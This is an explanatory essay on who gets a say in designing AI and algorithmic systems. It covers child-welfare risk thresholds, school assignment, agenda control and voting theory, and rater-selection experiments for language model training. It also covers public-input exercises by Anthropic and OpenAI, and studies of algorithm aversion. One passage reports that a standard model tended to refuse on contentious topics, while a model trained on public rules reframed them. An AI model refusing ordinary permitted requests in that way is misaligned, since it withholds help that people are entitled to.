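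Some people don't have settled preferences to report. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines San Francisco's system for assigning children to public schools, in which families ranked schools and an algorithm tried to give them the highest choice it could. Families could choose among 72 elementary schools. Parents said that learning about the schools was slow and frustrating, and many relied on tips from people they knew. White, well-off parents said that their peers strongly preferred the same few schools. A family's ranking therefore depended partly on how much free time it had and whom its members talked to.

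### Power over the decision

An agency that only consults families chooses w itself, so it can listen carefully and still set w to zero. Power gives families some control over w, for example through half the votes on the board that sets the costs or a veto over the result.

Families' power to force a choice on the agency changes the design only if the agency would otherwise have chosen something else. An agency that already planned to use a weight of 0.5 will build the same tool whether or not families can force it to. The power may still matter to the families, since the agency's next director might plan differently.

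Stakeholders also need to keep their power after a system launches. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. It reports that even highly participatory projects often dissolve at launch, and control then returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. Families who got a threshold raised to 0.4 could find it back at 0.2 a year later. *The urban right to AI* (2026) cites warnings in planning research that participation without enforceable authority is open to capture. It therefore favours rights to audit a system and conditions that automatically pause it.

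Some specialists want to go further and give decision rights to the communities who live with a system. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in Montréal where 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates consistently argued for this. The design process it proposes includes community vetoes. The workshops show that people who work on these questions like the idea, but not what a veto would do to a system.

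### Power over the options

A veto can be weak if someone else writes the proposal. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed votes in which one group controls what goes on the ballot. Voters must choose between the proposal and the status quo, so they can't hold out for the option they would like best.

The next table gives the total expected cost of several options for the same ten cases, assuming for simplicity that nobody would investigate any of them without the tool.

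| Option | Cases flagged | Total cost, by families' values | Total cost, by caseworkers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Threshold 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Threshold 0.4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 7 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Suppose families can veto the tool but only the agency can propose one. The agency offers a threshold of 0.3. Families accept because 8.25 is better than 10, and their veto has removed only one flag. If the agency held the veto instead, families could propose 0.6. The agency would accept because 8 is far better than 20 by the caseworkers' values. The preferences and the veto rule are the same in both cases, but the tool flags seven cases when the agency proposes and four when families do.

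Adjusting w is weaker still, because no value of w amounts to not building the tool. Every weight from 0 to 1 produces a tool that flags at least four of the ten cases. Some families may object to the county scoring them at all, even if the tool never makes a mistake about them. That cost applies to every case, flagged or not, and Elkan points out that adding the same amount to every entry in a table of costs doesn't change which decisions are best. So the families' ideal threshold remains 0.6 however much they dislike being scored. But if each family puts that cost at 0.5, the ten cases add 5 to the total. The total cost to families is then 11 with even the best tool and 10 with no tool, so they would rather not have one. Anyone who asks them only about the two kinds of error will not learn this.

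Agencies sometimes leave out the option of not deploying a tool. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners who had worked on participatory projects. Several in the public sector said that legislation had required risk assessment tools, so stakeholders could discuss how to deploy one but not whether to.

In San Francisco, families could rank existing schools, but they could not use the ranking to ask for a different school policy. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council, for example, wanted good programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities to attend one. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.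 Robertson and Salehi note that schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The district voted in 2018 to replace the system. Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weigh features of schools, comment on the algorithm's priority rules and deliberate together, though they did not test these ideas.

Adding options won't always change the result. If families object only to the errors, they prefer a tool with a threshold of 0.6 to no tool, and adding "no tool" to the list makes no difference. Somebody also has to be able to carry out an option. Parents can propose better neighbourhood schools to a team that writes assignment software, but the team can't build them.

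### The case against involving more people

Participants are rarely typical of the people a system affects. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) observe in *Power to the People?* that invitations usually miss the worst-off, including people who can't read well, have no spare time or don't know the right people. This can distort a design. If the families who volunteer put the costs at 2 and 3 rather than 3 and 2, then with a weight of 0.5 the tool flags seven cases instead of six, and the agency can still say it gave families an equal voice.

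*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests reducing the problem by selecting a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or by letting stakeholders elect representatives. Participants in the Montréal workshops wanted budgets to cover childcare and travel. Even with these measures, people can still decline, and researchers sometimes have good reasons not to ask. For ethical reasons, researchers who interviewed 12 parents and social workers about fairness left out the parents who probably had the most to say, those with experience of Allegheny County's child welfare system.

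Another objection is that stakeholders want incompatible things. Caseworkers prefer a threshold of 0.2 and families prefer 0.6, so a threshold of 0.4 gives neither group what it wants. Interests also conflict within families, because a wrongful flag hurts parents and children, while a missed case mainly hurts the child. Giving parents more weight could make children less safe. But these conflicts exist whether or not anyone asks about them, and a designer who sets the threshold alone also settles them, probably without telling anyone.

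Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, shows why it is hard to combine people's views fairly. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He wanted a rule to work for any set of individual rankings and to produce a consistent order. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too, and its choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet all these conditions.

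We can illustrate this by replacing the three unnamed options in an example from Conitzer and colleagues with a tool that flags families for investigation, a tool that offers families help, and no tool.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Investigate | Help | No tool |
| 4 | Investigate | No tool | Help |
| 9 | Help | No tool | Investigate |
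| 4 | No tool | Investigate | Help |
| 2 | No tool | Help | Investigate |

The same 23 people's rankings produce a different winner under each of three counting methods. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, and "no tool" wins with 25 points to 24 and 20. Instant runoff eliminates "no tool" because it has the fewest first choices, and "investigate" then beats "help" by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A majority prefers "investigate" to "help", "help" to "no tool", and "no tool" to "investigate", which forms a circle. The method drops the narrowest of these majorities, and "help" wins.

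The list of options also affects the result. Suppose the agency adds a second, slightly worse version of the investigation tool, and everyone ranks it directly below the original. With four options, a Borda count gives three points for a first choice. "Investigate" now wins with 43 points to 40 for "no tool", although nobody's ranking of the original options has changed.

These problems affect language models too. Developers commonly train them by having raters compare pairs of answers, fitting a scoring model to those choices, and adjusting the language model to produce answers that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under idealised conditions this method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and near-duplicate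 answers can change the outcome. In practice, the scoring model also has to generalise from limited data, and researchers have proved that a simple kind of scoring model can then rank one answer above another that every rater preferred. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

Raters' answers can also fail to show how strongly they feel. If each rater makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell these apart. Asking the same people one more question could therefore let designers take strong objections into account.

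Arrow's theorem is a weaker argument against involvement than it may seem. The usual way around it, as Conitzer and colleagues explain, is to let the group's choice between two options depend partly on how people rank other options, which permits many reasonable voting rules. The problem is also milder when the group is choosing a single number, such as a threshold. If each person likes a setting less the further it is from their own favourite, majority voting settles on the middle voter's favourite. And a designer who decides alone is a dictator in Arrow's sense, which his conditions were meant to rule out.

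Weighted costs avoid the theorem because they use more than rankings, but they need a common scale. If families state their costs as 30 and 20 instead of 3 and 2, their own threshold is still 0.6, but with equal weights the combined threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.56 and the tool flags four cases instead of six. Someone therefore has to decide how to measure costs and whose views should count before the calculation starts. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that social choice methods seem unable to settle these questions.

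Involvement also takes money and time. According to the OECD post, travel, translation and payments for community meetings in Malawi cost more than a typical AI development budget. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that full participation was "an absurd argument", because someone who joined in every decision would have no life left. Projects therefore often use stand-ins, such as educators whom one team asked to think like children. It may be better to involve people in the few decisions that depend most on values. In the example, one ratio captures the whole disagreement between families and caseworkers about errors.

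That also answers part of the objection that ordinary people lack the expertise to design AI. Estimating p takes statistical skill, but deciding how bad a wrongful investigation is compared with a missed case does not. People need to understand the consequences of their answers, and "six flags instead of eight" is easier to judge than "a threshold of 0.4". In 2014, a doctoral student's simulations led San Francisco's school officials to reject a change that would have made access to good schools less equal. Robertson and Salehi argue that, with enough support, families could use such tools too. Birhane and colleagues are right that this learning is a burden, and experts share it because they may know little about the lives of the people their system affects.

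### Participation as work and as cover

Some critics think the greater danger is involvement that makes a system look legitimate without changing it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. The last means long-term partnerships that benefit both sides.

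By their account, a huge number of people already participate in machine learning as workers. ImageNet, a dataset behind much of modern image recognition, contains millions of photographs that hundreds of thousands of people took and online workers labelled. People also help to train models when they edit Wikipedia or pick out pictures to prove they are human. Much of this work is unpaid, and people often do it without agreeing to it or even knowing. Like the families whose records trained the Allegheny model, they have no say in the system.

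Consultation can be just for show. Sloane and colleagues give the example of cities that require workshops before they approve a building project, where experts may hold the workshop and then ignore what people said. With a weight of 0.1, the invented agency could truthfully announce that it had listened to families and raised the threshold from 0.20 to 0.24, even though the tool would still flag the same eight cases.

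Arnstein made this complaint in the 1969 article on the ladder of participation, writing that participation without power lets powerholders "claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit. Birhane and colleagues give an earlier example from the 1920s, when the British Empire enforced its rule in Africa through local chiefs, which gave that rule an appearance of consent.

Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent before using their work, letting them opt out and paying those who take part. They also want consultation to fit its setting, partnerships to be genuine and lasting, and researchers to build a database of failed participation projects. Their paper argues from examples and does not estimate how common participation-washing is. A meeting held for show can still be useful, since the agency may learn about the cancelled appointments. The practical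 test is whether the agency said beforehand what participants could change, and whether any decision then changed.

Birhane and colleagues argue that even sincere participation can't replace democratic government, especially when a private company convenes it or when a system helps to enforce the law. Participants in a company's workshop are there by invitation, and they lack the kind of right that citizens have to hold a legislature to account.

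### Instrumental and moral reasons

Advocates give different kinds of reasons for involving people, and each kind needs different evidence. Conitzer and colleagues expect wider input to make systems fairer, give more accurate answers to factual questions and win broader support. Other reasons concern who ought to decide. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) identified 26 organisations that encourage stakeholder involvement as a way to rebalance decision power.

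Testing the instrumental claim that involvement leads to a better system requires a definition of "better" and a comparison of systems designed with and without involvement. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the total harm from 10 to 7 by the families' values but raises it from 4 to 5 by the caseworkers' values. Involving families would appear to have made the tool worse in a study that counted only missed cases, and better in one that counted only wrongful flags. If the claim is only that people will support the system, surveys of trust are the right evidence.

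The moral claim that people should have a say in systems that affect them does not depend on such a comparison. If families had a fair vote and chose the same threshold as the agency, an advocate could still say the vote was worth holding. Whether people had a fair say depends on facts about the process, such as who could take part, which options were open and whether the result was binding. A finding that involvement improved accuracy would not show that the process was fair.

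Birhane and colleagues warn that a cost-benefit analysis may miss many benefits of participation, such as new knowledge and a sense of empowerment, because these are gradual and hard to measure. This is a fair warning about narrow measures, but advocates still need evidence. Someone who says a project empowered families should be able to name a decision those families can now make or block.

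## Experiments that change whose judgements train the model

Researchers can test fairly directly whether a language model behaves differently depending on whose judgements train it. They train copies of one model on different groups' judgements and compare how the copies behave. This is much harder with a tool like Allegheny County's, where several things changed at once.

### How judgements become behaviour

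A language model first learns to predict text, including rude and dangerous text. Developers then train it to give answers that people approve of. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that developers use raters' judgements to label training data, reward a model during training and test it.

One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the separate scoring model described earlier. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the one that raters scored higher more likely relative to the other. In its simplest form, it minimises

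−log σ(s(preferred answer) − s(other answer))

Here s is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If a share q of raters prefers answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B, the two sides pull in opposite directions. The pulls balance when

new ratio of A to B = original ratio × q/(1 − q)

Suppose 75 percent of women and 60 percent of men prefer A to B. Training on the women's judgements would triple the odds that the model produces A rather than B, while training on the men's would multiply them by only 1.5. An even split would leave the odds unchanged. Real training rarely reaches the balance the formula describes, and what a model learns from one pair also affects its other answers, but the formula shows how the choice of raters affects the design.

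Developers also write rules, in documents called policies, constitutions or model specifications, which human raters or the model itself can apply. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then uses the principles to judge pairs of answers. Model judgements based on a short document can therefore replace many thousands of human ratings.

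Rules still need interpretation. Oesterling and colleagues point out that a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether an answer may quote such language for educational purposes. Whoever applies the rule has to decide, and the model learns from that decision.

### The same models with different raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people online, almost all in the United States or Germany. Each person read five prompts with a model's answers and rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs.

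All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. All raters scored items from the same pool, so differences between groups should mostly reflect the raters rather than the material. Raters' scores differed on about 85 percent of the items.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and that Black participants' ratings for emotional awareness were "44 percent higher" than White participants'. Both figures are differences in odds. If 40 percent of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35 percent of men would. If 40 percent of White raters called an answer emotionally aware, about 49 percent of Black raters would.

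The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). In each comparison, both groups contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. Two human experts checked 50 answers, and agreement averaged 85 percent.

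Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'. Differences this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.002, 0.010 and 0.001, respectively).

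These effects did not carry over to the other measure. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no detectable difference to the model's emotional awareness. Training on emotional awareness ratings from liberal rather than conservative raters, or from White rather than Black raters, made no detectable difference to its toxicity.

### How large the effects are

A difference of 0.035 would lower an answer's toxicity score of 0.40 to 0.365, which few readers would notice. With the differences in emotional awareness, about 46 to 49 more answers in every 1,000 would count as emotionally aware. That could affect many conversations in a system with millions of users, but it would be hard to see in any one of them.

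Ali and colleagues also chose comparisons where the survey had already shown differences between groups. They tested gender on toxicity, and politics and ethnicity on emotional awareness. A developer who changed the mix of raters without evidence of such differences might well see a smaller effect.

The study also varied several technical choices. The table compares how much each one changed the toxicity score, calculated from the paper's averages.

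| Design choice | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of agree/disagree | 0.044 |
| Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training on toxicity ratings instead of emotional awareness ratings | 0.097 |
| DPO instead of a rival training method (GRPO), using both kinds of ratings | 0.139 |

Every technical choice mattered more than the raters' gender, and the choice of training method mattered about four times as much. A team that recruited raters carefully but combined their answers badly could therefore lose more than it had gained. These technical choices also affect whose views count, since a majority vote discards the views of outvoted raters.

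Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive approaches make models safer, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than majority voting did. Some of that advantage may come from having more training data. Each item had about three raters, so keeping every rating gives roughly three times as many judgements as combining them into one rating per item. But more data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also gives one rating per item, and it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping them all (by 0.229 from the untrained model, against 0.242).

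Majority voting probably worked less well because three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers. The researchers broke such ties at random, which may be why majority voting (0.158) did little better than picking one rater's answer (0.146). Training only on items where all raters agreed gave a reduction of just 0.039, but only about one item in seven met that condition. The results are a good reason to keep minority ratings, but weaker evidence that including more kinds of people generally makes a model less toxic.

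These results also don't show that White or liberal raters make better models. Black and conservative raters had found more of the original answers emotionally aware, so training on their ratings probably changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini gave the final scores, and its ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' than to others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that models standing in for human raters consistently diverged from some demographic groups. A fairer test would ask members of each group to rate the models trained on their own group's feedback and those trained on the other group's.

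### Choosing a jury

In most training methods, the mix of raters depends on who happened to label the data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to choose the mix deliberately when classifying online comments as toxic or not.

The system learns to predict how each person in a dataset would score a new comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. A moderator fills the 12 seats of a "jury" by specifying the jurors' race, gender and politics. The software then picks people from the dataset who fit and averages their predicted scores. It repeats this 100 times with different people and takes the median. A result of 1 or more, meaning at least "slightly toxic", counts as toxic. The jurors never see the comment, meet or deliberate.

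To see how the seats matter, suppose one group would give a comment 0.8 on average and another would give it 1.6. With k of the 12 seats going to the second group, the jury's average is

0.8 + 0.8 × k/12

This reaches 1 when k is 3, so the jury classifies the comment as acceptable if the second group has two seats and as toxic if it has three. But if the groups would give the comment ratings of 2 and 3, every possible jury would classify it as toxic.

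Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar platforms to design juries for an imaginary social network, and could analyse 16 of the juries. In the original dataset, 74 percent of the people whose ratings counted were White. About three-quarters of the jurors in the moderators' juries were non-White, 2.9 times the share in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. Ten of the 16 moderators said they gave priority to groups targeted in the sample comments. Some members of these groups would be indirect stakeholders, since abuse can affect people who never visit the site.

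The moderators' juries reversed 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversed decisions tended to involve divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about these comments 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the rest.

This number and the one Ali and colleagues found measure different things, so the larger number here does not necessarily mean a larger effect. A small change in a score can reverse a decision if the comment is near the threshold. The comparison also changed both the jury and the prediction method. Even for the same ten raters, the jury method predicted the average score more accurately than the standard classifier, with a typical error of 0.27 points instead of 0.41. Some of the reversals would therefore probably have happened with better prediction alone.

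Gordon and colleagues warn that a practitioner who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it.

### How much a rater's group predicts

Both experiments sorted people by demographic traits, but those traits are often a poor guide to what an individual thinks. In the jury study, a classifier given no information about the raters predicted their scores with an average error of 0.90 points. Adding the raters' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding each rater's identity reduced it to 0.61. Group membership accounted for less than a third of the total improvement.

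The raters in the study by Ali and colleagues also disagreed a lot within their own groups. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups.

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) compared hate speech classifiers that saw only a comment with classifiers that also received the rater's demographic details. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. In four test settings, the extra information changed AUC by −0.01, −0.01, 0.18 and 1.28 percentage points, and they counted only the last as a clear gain.

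The researchers then tested more models on two datasets. On the larger one, with 11,143 raters, simply adding demographics changed the results of trained classifiers by between −0.11 and 0.60 points. On the smaller one, with 262 raters, the range was −0.22 to 7.53 points. The model that gained the most had done worst without demographics, and it still trailed several others with them. When the researchers instead described the rater to a general language model without further training, its predictions got worse in five of six cases.

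Demographics helped most when raters largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. Cai and Zafarani suggest that agreement in training makes a group's pattern easier to learn, while disagreement in testing gives that pattern more to explain. More training data also helped, as did having the same combinations of traits in the training and test sets.

By contrast, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) found strong demographic patterns in several of the five datasets they examined in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Age was the strongest predictor of how people rated toxicity, offensiveness and doctors' communication with patients, and race was the strongest for politeness. A model with specialised components for different groups outperformed the models it was compared with for every demographic group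 in the toxicity data. But demographics had little influence on the safety ratings in the fifth dataset, so a trait that helps developers predict ratings on one question may help very little on another.

The effects that Ali and colleagues found can occur even if a rater's group only weakly predicts their individual ratings. Suppose again that 40 percent of women and 35 percent of men call an answer toxic. The best guess for any one rater is "not toxic" whether the rater is a woman or a man, so knowing their gender doesn't improve the guess. Yet 1,000 women would give about 50 more "toxic" ratings than 1,000 men, and a model learns from the total.

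Because these predictions are weak, a single Black rater or a single conservative can't represent a whole group, and a diverse panel may still leave out an important opinion. Developers who want to include people who have been harassed, for example, would probably do better to ask raters about that experience than to infer it from gender or race.

Not every disagreement calls for different raters. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement: raters may misunderstand the task, interpret a vague rule differently, or hold different values. Better instructions can fix a misunderstanding, and a clearer rule can remove some of the ambiguity. Only a conflict of values requires someone to decide whose view should count. In practice the causes overlap, because making a rule clearer can mean taking a side.

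### Rules written with the public

Ratings influence a model one example at a time. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public help write the general rules. The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults, aiming for a representative mix of age, gender, income and region. They also screened for some familiarity with AI, which made the discussion easier but left out people who might be affected by AI without knowing much about it.

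Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per person. The researchers removed hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant and duplicate statements.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers favoured statements that had support in both, using a score that multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. A statement with 80 percent support in each group would score 0.64, while one with 100 percent in one group and 50 percent in the other would score 0.5, although their average support is similar. The researchers then combined similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between answers, such as preferring the response that is most accessible to people with disabilities.

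Anthropic trained one model on these public rules and another on rules its staff had written. The two sets of rules overlapped by about half. The public's rules emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour.

The public model showed less bias than the standard model across nine social dimensions, such as age, race and disability, in a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the matter positively, while the standard model tended to refuse. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, people found them similarly helpful and harmless, and their answers reflected similar political views.

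The similarity in politics may partly result from how the researchers selected statements. They left out of the rules any statements that divided the two groups of participants, such as those about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Requiring support from both groups is stricter than a simple majority, but it still gives small minorities no protection, and it leaves the model without public guidance on the most disputed questions.

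It is also unclear which rules reduced the bias. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle. The public and in-house rules differed in style as well as in who wrote them, and a staff member could also have written positive rules about accessibility. The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but it does not show that the change required public input.

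When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added a principle from this research about respect for disability rights, but it did not adopt the public's rules as a whole.

### OpenAI's public-input exercises

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions early pilots in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company described a fuller exercise in August 2025.

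In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, three of which were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants could write in their own language but had to be able to read English.

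OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements mainly concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is probably weaker evidence about the document than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which likely influenced how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings might therefore match the public's even where the text is vague. The figure also compares people's judgements with an interpretation of the rules, not with ChatGPT's behaviour.

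OpenAI turned disagreements into proposals using both an automated process and a researcher who read participants' explanations. The researcher noticed some issues that the automated process missed, such as how a model should respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants had not considered. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they meant.

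LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, lists the main outcomes:

| What participants' responses supported | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Clarified that the rules allow it |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, citing the risk of large-scale targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, pending more research and product work |

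The change OpenAI adopted clarified a rule. OpenAI did not adopt the two requests that would have loosened its restrictions, at least at that stage. It may have had good reasons, since a person ranking four answers is not thinking about what happens when a political campaign sends a million personalised messages. But public input had the most effect where it conflicted least with what the company already wanted. OpenAI also writes that it is less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules.

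OpenAI still presents this as continuing work. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback mechanisms to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In the 2025 exercise, though, OpenAI's own reviewers kept control over the rules.

### Are raters active or passive?

Raters' judgements go straight into the training data, so they can change a model even if nobody at the company reads them. A parent at a public meeting, by contrast, has to persuade an official. Raters as a group may therefore have more influence than people whom a designer only consults.

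The raters still have little power over the design. In the study by Ali and colleagues, each person supplied 5 of the 5,475 ratings for toxicity. The researchers chose the topic of every prompt (gender), the five qualities people would rate, and the two qualities the models would learn from. They also excluded about a quarter of recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform answers. Those are sensible checks, but the raters had no say in them.

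The choice of question affected toxicity nearly three times as much as the raters' gender did. Raters who answered both questions had no control over which answers the researchers would use. Families face the same difficulty when they can vote on a threshold but an agency writes the ballot.

Raters often don't know how a developer will use their work, either. Ali and colleagues told participants their answers would help train future language models, which is more than many data workers learn. But a joke that is harmless in a comedy app might be toxic in a school tutor, and a rater who doesn't know which one the model is for can't take that into account. In jury learning, a moderator can seat a simulated version of a rater on a jury for a community the real person has never heard of, and the rater can't decline or see how the simulation voted.

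Most raters are therefore passive stakeholders. A rater who dislikes the questions can quit, but the developer can hire a replacement. Hiring a more diverse group changes whose opinions the model learns from without giving any of the raters a say in its design.

Participants in the Polis exercise came closer to being active. They could propose rules in their own words, and their votes helped determine which ones the researchers used for training. But Anthropic's staff and their partners set the cut-off, rewrote the statements and chose how to test the model. Participants also had no vote on whether Anthropic would use the rules in its products, and the company later adopted one principle.

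## Experiments that change how much say people have

The rater experiments changed who took part but not how much control they had. To test the effect of control, researchers can randomly assign people different amounts of it and compare the results. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in skill, patience and attitude to computers, so a clear difference between them afterwards probably comes from the difference in control.

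Giving people real control over a system's design is hard in a laboratory. Experimenters have often varied something easier, such as people's control over the system's output or what they hear about how it was built.

### Adjusting an algorithm's forecasts

People often abandon an algorithm after they learn that it makes mistakes, even if its forecasts are better than theirs. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether giving people a little control would change this. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 high school students to estimate the student's percentile on a maths test, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model's estimates for the same task were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

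Before starting, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. The experiments varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. The first study involved 288 people in a university laboratory, and the second 816 people online.

| Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
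|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but only to 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |

Giving people a little control made a large difference, but giving them more added almost nothing. The gap between 68 and 71 percent is well within what chance would produce. People also did not use all the control they had. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

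In both studies, people who could adjust a model's forecasts made smaller errors than people who could not. This was mainly because more of them used the model, not because their adjustments improved the forecasts.

A third study, with 818 people online, measured satisfaction. This time the researchers assigned each person a method for the first ten forecasts. Some had to accept the model's forecasts, some could move them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. Both groups with control were more satisfied than the group without it, and the 10-percentile limit made no detectable difference. But the people with no control were significantly more accurate than those with complete freedom.

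Participants then saw their results and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 percent now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. Having some control seems to have improved their opinion of the model's forecasting relative to their own. Another explanation is that the people without control had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how large their errors would be.

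Having some control over forecasts makes people more willing to use them, whether they come from an algorithm or another person. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people another person's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose them from 21 to 41 percent for the person's forecasts and from 46 to 69 percent for the model's.

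*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a study of 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51 percent chose to use them, compared with 74 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. Showing people how the model used the weather and the time of day made no detectable difference (64 percent chose the model with the explanation and 60 percent without), though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

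Average error in that study fell from 128 bikes with no adjustment to 110 with limited adjustment and 100 with complete freedom. The model's average error was about 80, so all three groups would have done better on average by accepting its predictions.

The participants in these experiments controlled how they used a model but did not change the model itself. They were passive stakeholders in its design, like a screener in Allegheny County who overrides a score. The experiments therefore measured use, accuracy and attitudes, not design outcomes.

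Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) gave people a role closer to design by letting them choose how to train the model. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to rely on the result, but choosing which factors the model would consider did not. Giving people control over both training and output did not increase their willingness more than either one alone. Cheng and Chouldechova also repeated the earlier kind of experiment and only partly confirmed its results, so the size of the effect may depend on the task and the participants.

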